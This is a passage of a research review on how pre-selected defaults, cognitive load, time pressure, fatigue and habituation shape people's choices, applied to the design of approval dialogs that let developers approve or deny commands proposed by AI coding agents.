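The second explanation is that people take the default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, concluded from four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving that default effects occur partly because the choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. A preregistered replication, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, repeated three of the experiments with 602 people in the United States and reached the same result. People willing to donate their organs were more likely to think that enrolment should be the default. Others inferred from a policymaker's default what the policymaker thought people should do.

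Treating a default as advice is reasonable when the person who set it knows more than the chooser and wants the same thing. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) tested this in laboratory experiments where one participant set a default for another. Defaults carried more information when their interests were closely aligned. Whether people accepted a default depended on that alignment and on how good their own information was.

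Altmann, Falk and Grunewald's second experiment compared defaults with open advice. They planned to recruit 576 people, who would make 14,400 choices in all, according to the experiment's registration, *Defaults vs. Direct Advice* (2018). The first player set a default for the second in one condition and sent a message in the other. People were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. This suggests either that a default influences people beyond the recommendation it conveys, or that people are less wary of a recommendation when it comes as a default.

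This is the most worrying result for a dialog that pre-selects Approve. A developer who can't judge `rm -r old-data` may assume the tool highlighted Approve because the command is safe. That assumption is usually wrong. If a designer set the same default for every command, long before the agent proposed this one, the default carries no information about whether this folder matters. A written recommendation, such as "We recommend approving this", would at least prompt some people to ask who is recommending it and on what basis.

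A pre-selected Deny can also act as advice, by warning the developer about a request. But if every request carries the same warning, including the 99 in 100 that are harmless, the developer can't use it to identify the risky ones. To make the default informative, the designer would have to vary it with the risk of the request. People would then have good reason to follow it, but they would probably also follow it when the program's risk estimate was wrong.

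Trust affects how far people follow this kind of advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Consumers in the survey by Altmann and colleagues commonly believed that companies set defaults strategically. A developer who thinks the vendor cares more about finishing tasks quickly than keeping files safe may discount a pre-selected Approve. A developer who trusts the vendor, perhaps because the agent has worked well for months, is less likely to do so.

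Telling people about a default generally seems to leave its effect about as strong as before. In *Nudgeability*, de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) found this when they reviewed experiments in which researchers disclosed that an option was pre-selected, what the pre-selection was for or how it worked. In one study, twice as many people stayed with the default after learning about it. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests this can happen because openly disclosing a default turns an implicit recommendation into an explicit one.

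A designer could state that the highlighted button is not a recommendation, though moving the highlight would be simpler. Dinner and colleagues propose such a disclaimer for cases where implied endorsement causes the effect. The disclosures that de Ridder and colleagues describe told people that a default might influence them but didn't deny that it was advice.

### Treating the default as what one already has

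The third explanation is that people treat the default as already theirs and judge the alternative by what they would lose. Dinner and colleagues tested this with a story about a renovated house. A contractor has fitted 18 light bulbs and offers to replace them with another type without charging for labour. In one version the fitted bulbs are incandescent and cost $9 in total. In the other they are compact fluorescent bulbs, which use less electricity but cost $54.

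In the first experiment, with 190 participants in the analysis, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already fitted in the house, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were fitted. Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts and marked which type of bulb each thought favoured. They tended to list more points in favour of the fitted bulbs, and to list them earlier. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, according to which people weigh a choice by asking themselves questions one after another, and the answers to the first question make answers to the next harder to think of. On this account, a default matters because people begin by asking what is good about it.

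A second experiment gave similar results, but neither could show that the order of thoughts caused the choice, because people who already preferred a bulb may have thought of its advantages first. Dinner and colleagues therefore set the order themselves in a third experiment, with 126 participants. Among participants who had to list the case for the default bulb before the case for the alternative, the default changed choices by 39 percentage points. Among those who had to start with the alternative, the difference was 7 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the true difference in the second group could be larger than 7 points.

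This is harder to apply to an approval dialog, because two things could count as the status quo. If the developer is thinking about the files, the status quo is that the folder `old-data` exists, which favours Cancel whichever option the dialog pre-selects. But the agent is in the middle of a task, and a developer thinking about the task may see continuing as normal and refusing as an interruption. The light-bulb experiments didn't have this ambiguity, because the default bulbs were the ones already in the ceiling.

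The third experiment suggests that designers could try beginning a dialog with what the developer stands to lose, such as "Deletes 214 files. No other copy found." An agent's dialog often gives the agent's reason for the command, such as "Removes a folder that no program in the project uses", which puts the case for approval first. By analogy with the bulbs, starting with the loss might weaken the pull of a pre-selected Approve, or reduce the number of people who override Deny without thinking. This would be easy to test, although the participants in the experiment had to write their reasons down, which takes far more thought than reading a line of text.

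### A pre-selection that looked accidental

These defaults were all conspicuous, because the questions themselves described the state's rule about donors and the bulbs in the ceiling. In many dialogs, the pre-selected option is only a highlighted row or a filled-in circle that nobody mentions. In *The default pull*, Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) studied this kind of default with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger who has no say.

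The 82 participants each divided 10 points in each of four rounds, worth $10 in total, by picking from a list of 13 possible divisions. The list was in a new random order each round. In three rounds, the top row was already selected when the list appeared, as in many web forms, and the instructions never mentioned this. Depending on the round, the selected option was to keep everything, split the points equally or give everything away.

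The row selected in the first round influenced how much people gave over all four:

| Selected row in the first round | Average amount given, out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | $1.47 |
| None | $2.09 |
| Equal split | $2.71 |
| Give everything away | $3.14 |

The highest and lowest averages differed by about 17% of the money. Few people chose "give everything away" when it was pre-selected. Many chose an equal split instead, as if the default had made them consider being generous. Dhingra and colleagues call this a "default pull", meaning that the default changes what people want even when they reject it.

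The menu in the folder dialog could have the same effect. If it opens at "Always allow", a developer who finds that excessive may settle on "Allow for this chat", when they would have chosen "Allow this time" if the menu had opened there. A test that only counted how many people accepted "Always allow" would miss this. A dialog with just two buttons has no middle option, so the default could only affect the choice by switching it from one answer to the other.

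The first default also influenced later rounds. People's choices closely followed their first one, even though the pre-selected row had changed and they had to search a reordered list to find the same division. For an agent that prompts repeatedly, the default on the first dialog of a session might therefore matter more than later defaults.

Participants were poor judges of whether the pre-selected row had influenced them. Of the 69 who answered questions afterwards, 20 hadn't noticed that a row was selected, and only three of the 37 whom the researchers asked directly said it had influenced them. If people can't tell when a default has influenced them, asking them can't rule out implied endorsement as a cause. This weakens a result from the light-bulb study, where people who said they had gone along with the contractor's apparent wishes were not significantly more likely to keep the default.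 Dinner and colleagues took that as a sign that implied endorsement played little part in their scenario. A vendor that asked users whether the highlighted button affects them would likewise learn very little from their answers.

Dhingra and colleagues argue that their design rules out implied endorsement because the selected row looked like an accident, but their survey casts some doubt on this. In another group, the researchers asked the 26 people who had noticed the row why they thought it was selected, and 18 suspected in some way that the experimenter was trying to influence them. People who suspect this may choose the selected option for that reason.

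### Strong preferences and the distance from real dialogs

Defaults have the least effect on people who know what they want. In their review, De Ridder and colleagues describe a default that sent part of people's tax refunds into a savings account, which failed with people who had already planned how to spend the money. Another default, meant to encourage hotel guests and others to reuse towels, had little effect on people who cared strongly about the environment, since they intended to reuse their towels anyway. From such studies, De Ridder and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for further work, that default effects follow an inverted U: they are small among people firmly for or against the option and largest among those who are ambivalent or undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues also suggest preference strength as an explanation, but they lacked the data to test it.

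A developer at an approval dialog strongly wants to finish the task, which favours approving whatever the dialog pre-selects, but may have only a weak opinion about `old-data`, or none. The default should hardly matter for a familiar test command, because the wish to finish decides the choice, but it could matter a lot for a command that makes the developer hesitate.

This would favour a Deny default if people hesitated more over harmful requests than over harmless ones, as in the earlier example of a quick glance. But people don't hesitate over a harmful command that looks routine.

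Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people can consider a decision important without having a settled view, and may then make an effort to find out more. They expect defaults that work by saving effort to become less effective in such cases. Defaults that people take as advice could remain effective, since someone looking for guidance may find it in the highlighted button.

Defaults can influence even people who have relevant expertise or money at stake. Dhingra and colleagues recount an experiment by Korobkin in which law students advised imaginary clients on a contract. The students preferred different terms depending on which terms the law would supply by default. Dhingra and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which both let drivers give up part of their right to sue after an accident in return for cheaper insurance. In Pennsylvania, where the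 full right was the default, 75% of drivers paid to keep it, compared with 20% who paid for it in New Jersey, where the limited right was the default.

Even so, nearly all of these people were making a single choice at their own pace. The drivers could take days over their insurance forms. In the second light-bulb experiment, participants took 43 seconds on average to decide about an imaginary house, with nothing else to do and no agent waiting for an answer.

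## Whether busy or hurried people accept the default more often

Experiments have given mixed results on whether busy or hurried people accept the default more often. In some, the default matters far more to people who are busy or short of time, and in others it matters just as much as it does to anyone else. The question is relevant to approval dialogs because they tend to open while people are doing something else. For example, a developer may be reviewing code in one window when an agent asks to delete a folder in another. The Agentic AI Wiki playbook is based on the assumption that someone in this position would rely on the default more than someone with time to think.

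The disagreement arises partly because "busy" covers several conditions. Cognitive load is the demand that other tasks place on attention and working memory while a person is choosing, as when a developer is keeping the details of a bug in mind. Time pressure may come from a deadline or just from wanting to finish quickly. Fatigue builds up over hours of effort and can remain when nothing else is competing for attention. A developer late in the day may have all three, but researchers usually study them separately.

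### Remembering a number while doing sums

The best evidence that mental load matters comes from a laboratory experiment in Bonn, reported in *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2019). The 564 participants worked on two tasks at once. In each of 20 rounds, they saw a number for ten seconds and had to type it in 30 seconds later. Some had to remember seven digits and others only two, which takes almost no effort. During those 30 seconds, they could try to work out which of three sums, each of six numbers, was the largest. One answer, picked at random, was already selected and counted as theirs unless they changed it. Recalling the number earned €0.40, and choosing the right sum earned €0.10.

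In the basic version, the screen stayed blank unless the participant held down a key to see the sums, so the researchers could record whether anyone looked.

| Share of rounds | Two digits to remember | Seven digits to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the default | 31.8% | 60.0% |
| Kept it when it was right | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| Kept it when it was wrong | 9.4% | 48.1% |
| Never looked at the sums | 2.5% | 32.1% |

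The default was right in 30% of rounds, and people who had to remember two digits kept it about that often. People who had to remember seven digits kept it nearly twice as often, and almost all of the additional defaults they kept were wrong.

Anyone who never looked at the sums kept the default automatically, and Altmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 70% of the increase. The figures imply that when participants did look, they kept the default about 41% of the time with seven digits and 30% with two, so load had a smaller effect on people who looked. They also chose the right sum less often with seven digits, about 73% of the time compared with 85% with two.

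The heavier load had a larger effect on people who scored lower on a short reasoning test, which a random subset of participants took afterwards. It raised the share of defaults kept by 31 percentage points among those who scored below the median and by 12 points among those above it. The top quarter showed no increase.

### Getting people to look, and what it costs

Altmann and colleagues also tried two ways of getting people to engage with the sums. One was to leave the sums on screen the whole time. Participants who had to remember seven digits then kept the default in 40.6% of rounds instead of 60.0%, close to the 41% for people who had chosen to look at the sums.

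The other was an active choice, with nothing pre-selected. Participants picked the options that were defaults in the other versions 33.8% of the time, if rounds with no answer count as keeping the default. Compared with this active choice, participants chose the default somewhat more often when it stayed in view and far more often when they could leave it unseen.

Both changes helped with the sums and hurt recall. For people with seven digits to remember, the results were:

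| Version | Right sum | Number recalled | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums hidden until the participant presses a key | 59.1% | 77.9% | 37.1 cents |
| Sums always visible | 72.0% | 73.3% | 36.5 cents |
| No default | 68.8% | 74.4% | 36.7 cents |

The drop in recall was only weakly significant, but it cancelled the gains because recalling the number paid four times as much as a correct sum. If the two had paid the same, these changes in accuracy would have left people better off. A dialog about deleting the only copy of last year's measurements may matter far more than the developer's current task, which would justify breaking their concentration, but a request to read a file probably doesn't justify it.

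*Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2022), the journal version of the paper, adds evidence on rewards. *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)* (Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht, 2023) reanalysed its data and reproduced all the main results. The report's tables show that when the sums paid more relative to recall, the share of rounds in which people never looked at the sums fell from about 31% to about 12%. People therefore ignored the sums partly because they chose to put their attention where it would earn more, and they could change that choice when the rewards changed.

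The same tables include an online experiment in which the other task was a matching-pairs game. Drawing people's attention to the choice lowered the share of pairs they found from 73% to 62%, a much larger drop than in the laboratory.

*The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) reports a later experiment in which high-quality defaults improved results on both the task with the default and the other task, because people could use the attention they saved elsewhere. This supports defaults in general, but it applies to approval dialogs only to the extent that the designer can tell which answer is right.

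### Two seconds to decide

White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) studied time pressure in *The Limits of Defaults*. They gave people an extra ten cents and asked whether they would donate it to a charity. For some participants the default was to donate, and for others it was to keep the money. In three of their experiments, some people had two seconds to answer and others had as long as they liked.

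| Experiment | Time to decide | Donated when that was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 119 people | Two seconds | 73% | 31% |
| | No limit | 50% | 57% |
| Third, 222 people | Two seconds | 86% | 32% |
| | No limit | 74% | 57% |
| Fourth, 637 people | Two seconds | 86% | about 30% |
| | No limit | 66% | 64% |

The "about 30%" can be calculated from the other figures for that experiment. The fourth experiment is the most convincing, because White and colleagues registered their plans in advance and recruited a nationally representative US sample. They pooled the results of all their experiments, which included 2,359 people, and estimated a default effect of 45 percentage points when people had two seconds to decide and 10 points when they had no time limit.

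The results look much as they would if some people ran out of time. If 46% of the people with two seconds in the second experiment kept whatever was selected, and the other 54% chose as people did with no time limit, the share donating would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 73% under the donate default and 0.54 × 0.57 = 31% under the other, as observed. The same calculation fits the third experiment if about 45% kept the default, and roughly fits the fourth with 55%.

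This arithmetic doesn't explain why those people kept the default. They may have been too slow to change it, a possibility White and colleagues raise, or being rushed may have made them more willing to accept it. Two results favour the first explanation. In the third experiment, people with a two-second limit took two seconds on average, with very little variation, which suggests that many of them ran out of time. In the fourth, the researchers told only half the participants how long they had. Among those with two seconds, the default effect was 65 points for people who weren't told the limit and 46 points for people who were, and who could therefore get ready to click before the page closed.

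White and colleagues suggest a different explanation for that last result, that people who knew about the limit suspected an attempt to influence them and corrected for it. They also note that participants with two seconds did not report feeling less able to make the choice they wanted. This is evidence against the idea that people ran out of time, though people in the experiments on hidden pre-selections were poor judges of what had influenced them.

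The first experiment had no time limit. Overall, its 122 participants donated about equally often under either default. When donating was the default, those who answered in less than 1.6 seconds donated more often, and those who took longer than 3.9 seconds donated less often. Since people set their own pace, speed may not have caused the difference. For example, someone who clicks through every page without reading would both answer quickly and keep the default.

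Few approval dialogs close after two seconds. Claude Code's countdown for some deletions lasts two minutes, which is enough time for anyone looking at the screen to respond. A stray key press that answers a dialog before the developer has seen it is a closer equivalent to a two-second limit.

### Forty-five seconds with no way to skip

Developers who hurry through a dialog could usually take a minute to think but would rather get back to work. Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives* (2021). They gave 202 students 12 decisions about insurance. In each one, a computer would draw one of 100 squares, and the student would lose money if the square was one of four colours and they hadn't insured that colour. Students saw only ten of the squares before deciding. The screen started with either no insurance or full insurance selected, and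 students could press Confirm to accept that or use other buttons to add or remove colours.

When students worked at their own pace, they insured an average of 2.07 colours when the default was no insurance and 2.57 when it was full insurance. They spent about 16 seconds on each screen, and ten seconds or less in 48% of cases. Other students, who had to stay on each screen for exactly 45 seconds, insured 2.33 colours when the default was no insurance and 2.26 when it was full insurance, so the default effect disappeared.

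Ortmann and colleagues conclude that defaults work partly by sparing people the effort of deciding. When students could leave early, thinking took time they could have spent on something else, but they gave up much less by thinking when they had to stay. Those who had to stay may also have started adjusting the insurance because they had nothing else to do. A developer forced to wait would probably turn to another window instead.

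It is less clear whether people who choose to take longer are also less likely to keep the default. The 2021 working paper found no significant link. The published version, *Defaults and cognitive effort* (Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues, 2023), reports that students who spent longer on a decision were more likely to move away from the default. This is weak evidence that thinking makes people less likely to keep the default, because the extra clicks needed to change the insurance also take time.

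Two earlier studies found that decision time made no difference, but White and colleagues argue that neither tested it properly. In the light-bulb experiment by Dinner and colleagues, even the fast half took around 20 seconds. Steffel and colleagues asked some participants to take at least a minute over a choice, but people took four and a half to five minutes with or without that request, so it could not have had much effect.

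### Load without a change in the default effect

The clearest result against an effect of mental load comes from *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (van Gestel et al., 2020). In the study, 840 adults in the United Kingdom imagined renting a new apartment and chose from 14 environmentally friendly features, each adding £2 to £8 to the monthly rent. Either all or none of the features were selected at the start. Before choosing, half the participants memorised a straight line of four dots, and the rest memorised a scattered arrangement of five.

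People found the scattered dot pattern much harder than the line, rating its difficulty at 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6. The default had a very large effect, as people ended up with 11.75 features when all were selected at the start and 5.60 when none were. This effect was the same whichever pattern they had in mind. Among people who started with everything selected, a further test ruled out a difference of more than about one feature between the two patterns. Leaving out participants who had written the dots down or failed to recall them did not change the results.

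In a second study, van Gestel and colleagues told half of 372 people to think carefully and to expect to give at least three reasons for their choices. These people chose about one feature fewer than the others, whichever default they had, but the default effect did not shrink significantly. This fits poorly with the insurance experiment, where more time was enough to remove the effect.

Cognitive load was less of an obstacle in the apartment study than in the Bonn study. Participants had no time limit, earned nothing extra for remembering the dots, and couldn't move on without reaching the list of features. Choosing a dishwasher also takes less working memory than adding up three columns of figures.

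Auditors are supposed to be sceptical of what a company tells them. *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges on Decision‐Making* (Erfanian, Meunier and Gajewski, 2026), which also used dots, tested how load and defaults affect this scepticism in a standard audit exercise. Load only slowed people down. Defaults made them faster and, under load, more accurate, as long as the pre-selected answer was the most probable one. When it wasn't, the default made them less accurate.

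The slower answers suggest that people made up for the load by taking more time, which the participants in Bonn could not do. But the result isn't simply evidence against an effect of load, because it was under load that a well-chosen default improved accuracy.

If people at approval dialogs behave like the auditors, a Deny default would lower their overall accuracy, since most requests are harmless. But accuracy counts a wrong refusal the same as a wrong approval.

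In their review, de Ridder and colleagues report that most studies found nudges no more effective when people were under cognitive load, short of time or low in self-control. They even write that there is no evidence that scarce cognitive resources lead to greater default effects, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Bonn. Many of the studies behind their general conclusion tested nudges other than defaults, such as placing a snack within easy reach or providing sugar tongs to make snacks harder to pick up. Van Gestel is an author of both the review and the apartment study, so the two are not independent.

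In at least one experiment with an actual default, time pressure had no additional effect on what people chose. Van Gestel and colleagues cite this 2018 experiment by Gärtner, in which people divided money with a stranger after seeing a default division.

### Tired nurses and their usual judgments

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence is a study that found judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Critics argued that the study probably overestimated the effect, and later studies of judges have found evidence both for and against it.

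In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues think that much of this literature is unreliable because the hypothesis is so loose that researchers can find some pattern in a day's decisions and call it fatigue afterwards. To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues wrote a registered report, in which a journal accepts the study plan before the researchers have the data.

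Andersson and colleagues used data from a Swedish telephone advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their "personal defaults", meaning the rating each nurse gives most often for a given kind of complaint, such as chest pain. The term is confusing, because nothing on the nurse's screen was pre-selected.

Calls went to nurses in an essentially random order, and shifts overlapped in the afternoon. The researchers could therefore compare nurses who had been working for 6.5 hours on average with colleagues who had been working for about half an hour and were taking calls from the same queue. The odds of choosing the personal default were 7% higher for the nurses near the end of their shift, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. The odds were 9%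 lower before the break, when nurses should have been more tired, but this could also be due to chance.

The researchers had also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings as a precaution, but found no good evidence of this either. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

The share of calls that received the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% around eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues gave this pattern little weight as evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the mix of callers and the availability of local clinics change over the day.

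A developer who approves almost every request has Approve as a personal default, whichever button the dialog highlights. If fatigue pushed people towards their usual answer, it would make this developer less likely to accept a pre-selected Deny. The nurses showed no sign of this effect, but their work differs from answering dialogs in important ways. They handled about 21 calls in a typical shift and had to talk to each patient, while some users of coding agents face hundreds of prompts in a session and can dismiss each one with a click. Nurses also have software that guides them through a patient's symptoms. The study used time at work as a proxy for fatigue and did not ask the nurses how tired they felt.

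### An account that fits most of the results

Load and hurry may strengthen a default only when they stop people from attending to the choice at all or leave too little time to change the answer. People who look at the choice and have time to respond would then follow the default about as often as usual, even if they are partly distracted. This explanation would reconcile many of the findings, but none of these studies tested it directly.

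In the Bonn study, most of the effect of cognitive load came from people who never looked, and the effect shrank when the sums stayed on screen. Participants in the apartment study had no time limit and could not skip the list, and load made no difference. Participants in the auditing study also had to answer, and load only slowed them down. In the donation experiments, the default effect was large when people had two seconds to respond and small or absent when they had no time limit.

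People in the Bonn experiment kept the default in 40.6% of rounds when they had to remember seven digits and 30.2% when they had to remember two, even though the sums were always visible. Adding numbers may use the same working memory as remembering digits, so people with seven digits may have paid attention to the sums but been unable to finish them. Judging `rm -r old-data` is probably more like adding than like choosing features for an apartment, because the developer has to recall what the folder contains and whether there is another copy. A developer with other things to remember might therefore accept the default more often, even after reading the dialog.

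The insurance experiment is a bigger problem for the explanation. Every student saw the screen and had to press Confirm, yet the default influenced even those who could take as long as they wanted. The explanation holds only if a glance followed by a click counts as not attending. That may be reasonable, but researchers can make the explanation fit any result if they decide who was attending only after seeing what people chose. A fair test would measure attention separately, as Altmann and colleagues did by having people hold down a key.

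These experiments also differ from approval dialogs in what happens when people do nothing. In the Bonn experiment, the screen moved on after 30 seconds, and anyone who had ignored the sums got the default answer. Most approval dialogs wait, so when a developer is too busy to notice one, the outcome depends on the rule for unanswered requests. If load mainly stops people from looking, that rule should matter more for busy users than the choice of default button does.

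When a dialog blocks their task, people in a hurry may instead rely more on the habit of clicking whatever lets them continue. In the insurance experiment, accepting the default was also the quickest way to finish, but accepting a pre-selected Deny delays the work.

Being busy therefore probably raises q, the share of prompts that people answer without reading, but it could raise or lower aA − aD, the share of those answers that the default changes. If a deadline raised q from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered aA − aD from 0.6 to 0.3, the default would still decide 24% of all prompts.

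## What repeated dialogs teach users to click

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly, and it does not require distraction. A rested, undistracted developer may still answer the two-hundredth dialog of the week without taking it in, because the previous 199 looked the same. Cognitive load ends with the competing task, so a developer who dismisses a dialog while fixing a bug may read the next one properly afterward.

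Habituation makes people stop looking at a dialog, but which button they then press depends on what they have learned from earlier dialogs. A safe default protects them only if they have learned not to override it.

### How quickly attention fades

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings repeatedly in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with more repeats.

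People need less effort to recognise anything familiar, so a weaker response in a scanner doesn't prove carelessness. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), also looked at behaviour. The researchers scanned people and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded warnings about privacy permissions less and less. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

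The overnight recovery suggests that a developer may look harder at the first few dialogs each morning, but a night's rest didn't fully undo the habituation.

### Two habits that usually lead to the same click

A developer who has stopped reading dialogs could get into the habit of accepting whatever is highlighted, or of looking for the button that lets work continue. In most software these are the same button, like "Next" in an installer. The two habits lead to different answers only when the dialog highlights the button that stops the work, such as Deny.

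In the formula for the saving from a Deny default, aA and aD are the shares of unread prompts that people approve when the dialog pre-selects Approve and Deny, respectively. Suppose a fraction h of unread answers come from people who click whichever button is highlighted, and the rest from people who look for the button that lets them continue. With Approve pre-selected, everybody approves, so aA = 1. With Deny pre-selected, only the second group approves, so aD = 1 − h. The difference aA − aD is h, which is the share of unread answers that change when the default moves from Approve to Deny.

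### Consent dialogs that resemble a licence agreement

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) describes a field experiment on how old habits affect responses to a new dialog. The researchers showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a typical consent dialog in 12 versions (a 2 × 2 × 3 design). Polite requests and button labels that made the decision sound voluntary both reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite wording would make people more willing to agree.

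Böhme and Köpsell think politeness had a small positive effect that a stronger effect hid. Computer users had clicked through many licence agreements, the legal terms shown when installing a program. The more the consent dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. A polite question looked less like one, so it may have prompted more people to consider their answer.

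The response times fit this account. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes the finding that over half of the users took less than eight seconds, too little time to read the whole notice. In Sauro's own data on about 2,500 people installing consumer software, the median time on the licence page was six seconds. Sauro points out that people have little reason to read a licence agreement when declining it means the program won't install.

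Licence agreements can't show which of the two habits people have, since "Accept" is the only way forward and often the highlighted button too. But the experiment suggests that habits carry over between programs, so a developer may already be habituated to an agent's approval dialog the first time it opens, if it looks enough like the consent boxes in other software.

### Browser warnings that people heed and ones they don't

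Browser security warnings make the two habits easier to tell apart, because they discourage people from continuing. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) is the largest field study of them, though it is now old. It recorded what people did at 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Each warning filled the page and had a button for leaving, but people could also click through to the site.

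Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site. The shares of warnings that people clicked through were:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
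| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People probably learn how often each kind of warning is right, which explains these figures better than a fixed habit would. If people always looked for the way forward, all of the figures would be close to 100%, and if they always did what the page recommended, the figures would be close to zero. According to Akhawe and Felt, nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct. Many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites.

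The gap between the browsers is harder to interpret. By default, Firefox remembered a site the user had chosen to trust, whereas Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine somebody who turns back from one suspect site and visits a second one nine times. The same decisions would give this person a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access when certain important sites had certificate errors, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Chrome's more frequent warnings may also have made its users pay less attention, but this study doesn't show by how much.

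People who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings were quick about it. Of these decisions, 47% took no more than 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds to reach the same share of decisions to leave. The most common kind of error also got the fastest response:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of these warnings | Clicked through | Time for about half to click through |
|---|---|---|---|
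| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. Another plausible explanation, which they mention, is that an expired certificate surprised people because the site had worked the day before. Either way, people responded differently to different errors, so at least some of them took in part of the page.

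Technical skill doesn't seem to stop people from clicking through warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so it isn't a general rule. Still, the Firefox result gives no reason to expect developers to be more careful than others with approval dialogs.

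*Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that people's browsing history affected how they responded to Chrome's malware warnings, and that they consistently heeded warnings about websites they had never visited. A coding agent that has worked well for months is more like a familiar website, so its user may discount a warning.

### Extra clicks and a box that started ticked

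Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from continuing past these warnings. Getting past a malware or phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet people did so more often in Chrome. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they need to. But they didn't design the study to test this, and the two browsers' warnings differed in other ways.

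Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out and put the option to proceed behind an extra link. More people turned back, but eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that few understood the threat or what data was at risk. The redesign changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the highlighted button. The result does show that design can move people to a safer answer without informing them, as a safe default is meant to do.

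The last step in overriding Firefox's certificate warning included a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. People unticked it 21.3% of the time, which is evidence, as Akhawe and Felt say, that some users were thinking. But there was no version in which the box started unticked, so we can't know how many of the people who left it ticked wanted a permanent exception.

The "Always allow" menu in the folder dialog works in much the same way, so users who habitually look for a way to continue can skip a pre-selected Cancel but leave a pre-selected scope unchanged.

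### Pre-ticked boxes and highlighted buttons in cookie banners

Cookie banners ask whether a website may store cookies, small files that can help the site and its advertisers track visitors. People in the European Union have been clicking on these banners since about 2009, so the banners are useful for studying habits. Researchers have also had many chances to change one part of a banner at a time.

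Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested nine banners on 36,530 visitors to a German shopping website. Some banners had Accept and Decline buttons, styled alike or with Accept in a contrasting colour. Others listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, with checkboxes that started ticked or empty. The banners didn't block the page, so visitors could ignore them.

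Highlighting Accept made a modest difference. Bielova (2022), in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*, calculates that 72% of visitors who responded to the banner accepted when the buttons looked alike, and 79% when Accept stood out. But when the boxes started unchecked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed every purpose.

The very large effect in the second result reflects effort as well as the default. With two buttons, accepting and declining take one click each. With empty boxes, refusing everything still takes one click, on Submit, but allowing everything requires ticking four boxes first. Most people who were willing to click Accept were evidently not willing to do that. A pre-selected Deny button in an approval dialog is much easier to override, so its effect should be closer to that of the highlighted button than to that of the empty boxes.

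People give more weight to the highlight when they describe their own behavior. In a survey by Giese and Stabauer that Bielova cites, 56.7% of 627 website visitors agreed at least somewhat that they click the most prominent button to close a banner quickly. But that button is usually Accept, which is also the quickest way to get back to the page, so these respondents may have been describing a habit of clicking whatever is quickest, not whatever is highlighted, without knowing it. When Utz and colleagues asked 45 people what would happen if they declined, 48% said they would accept for fear that the site or parts of it might not work.

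### Hiding the refusal

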